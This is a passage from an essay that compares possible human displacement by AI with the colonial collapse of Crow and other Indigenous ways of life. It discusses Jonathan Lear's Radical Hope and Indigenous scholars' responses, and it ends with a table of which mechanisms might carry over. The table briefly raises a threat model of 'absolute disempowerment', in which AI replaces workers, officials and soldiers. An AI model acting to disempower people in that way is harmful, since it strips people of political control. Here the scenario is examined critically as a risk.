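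Part of this criticism applies to writers on AI. When discussing the Crow, The Point refers to "the end of their culture" and quotes no living Crow. Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous cultures as a vivid example of life at the margins, but don't ask what AI might do to those cultures in particular.

But Whyte's criticism of the word "unprecedented" also supports making the comparison. If it is a mistake to ignore earlier catastrophes, writers on AI should study the Crow and the Potawatomi, preferably with their help. Indigenous scholars themselves connect past and present crises. The media scholar Candis Callison, who is Tahltan, argues in *Rethinking Our Histories and Relations with Climate Change* that climate change continues a crisis that began with colonialism in the late fifteenth century. In *Sharpening our moral clarity*, Ivakhiv (2022) quotes Kim TallBear, a Dakota scholar, who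 thinks the apocalypses that Indigenous and Black peoples suffered are now catching up with the states that settlers built. He says she describes a "radical hope" that might be available today.

Lear can also reply that some Crow took up the conversation, including the elders who questioned him on the reservation. Soon after *Radical Hope* was published, he gave a talk at the University of Montana and met Scott Bear Don't Walk, a Crow poet. According to *Indigenous inquiry* in the University of Chicago Magazine, the two men wrote to each other, and a year later Bear Don't Walk came to Chicago to study. Scholars there spent two and a half years going line by line through old manuscripts about the Crow, including a 1920s biography of Plenty Coups. According to the magazine, this was part of a wider collaboration with five members of the tribe, including Bear Don't Walk's father.

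This is a good defence of Lear, who learned from these people and left the future of Crow tradition to Crow poets and leaders. It is a weaker defence of everyone who has since used his book, because a few Crow agreeing to talk with a philosopher about their own future is different from agreeing to have their experience used as a warning about AI.

### Which mechanisms would carry over

| Mechanism | Condition it needed | Would AI displacement meet it? |
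|---|---|---|
| Hunger and infection kill people and stunt children | A lost food supply or new diseases, with little help | No, if people share the wealth; possibly, under absolute disempowerment |
| Harsh schools damage pupils and later their children | Officials who take children by force | No |
| Ideas of a good life lose their use | The activities behind them end, and nobody with standing honours a substitute | Partly, since most people now have several ways to do well |
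| People without work stop making plans | Little money and little that has to be done by a set time | Yes for the work; the money depends on redistribution |
| Lost work adds to deaths from drink and drugs | Long economic decline and dangerous drugs on sale | Unknown |
| Local control lowers youth suicide, if it really does | Communities small enough to run their own schools and clinics | Only where people keep running them |
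| A movement or revival restores part of a shared life | Followers who can meet, teachers or good records, and rulers who leave them alone | Probably, for as long as the tolerance lasts |
| A people stays together without a state | Rules that members can follow anywhere, and some institutions of their own | Yes for existing groups; humanity as a whole has no such rules |
| A people regains political control | Rulers who need it, can be persuaded, or fall from power | Perhaps not, if AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers |
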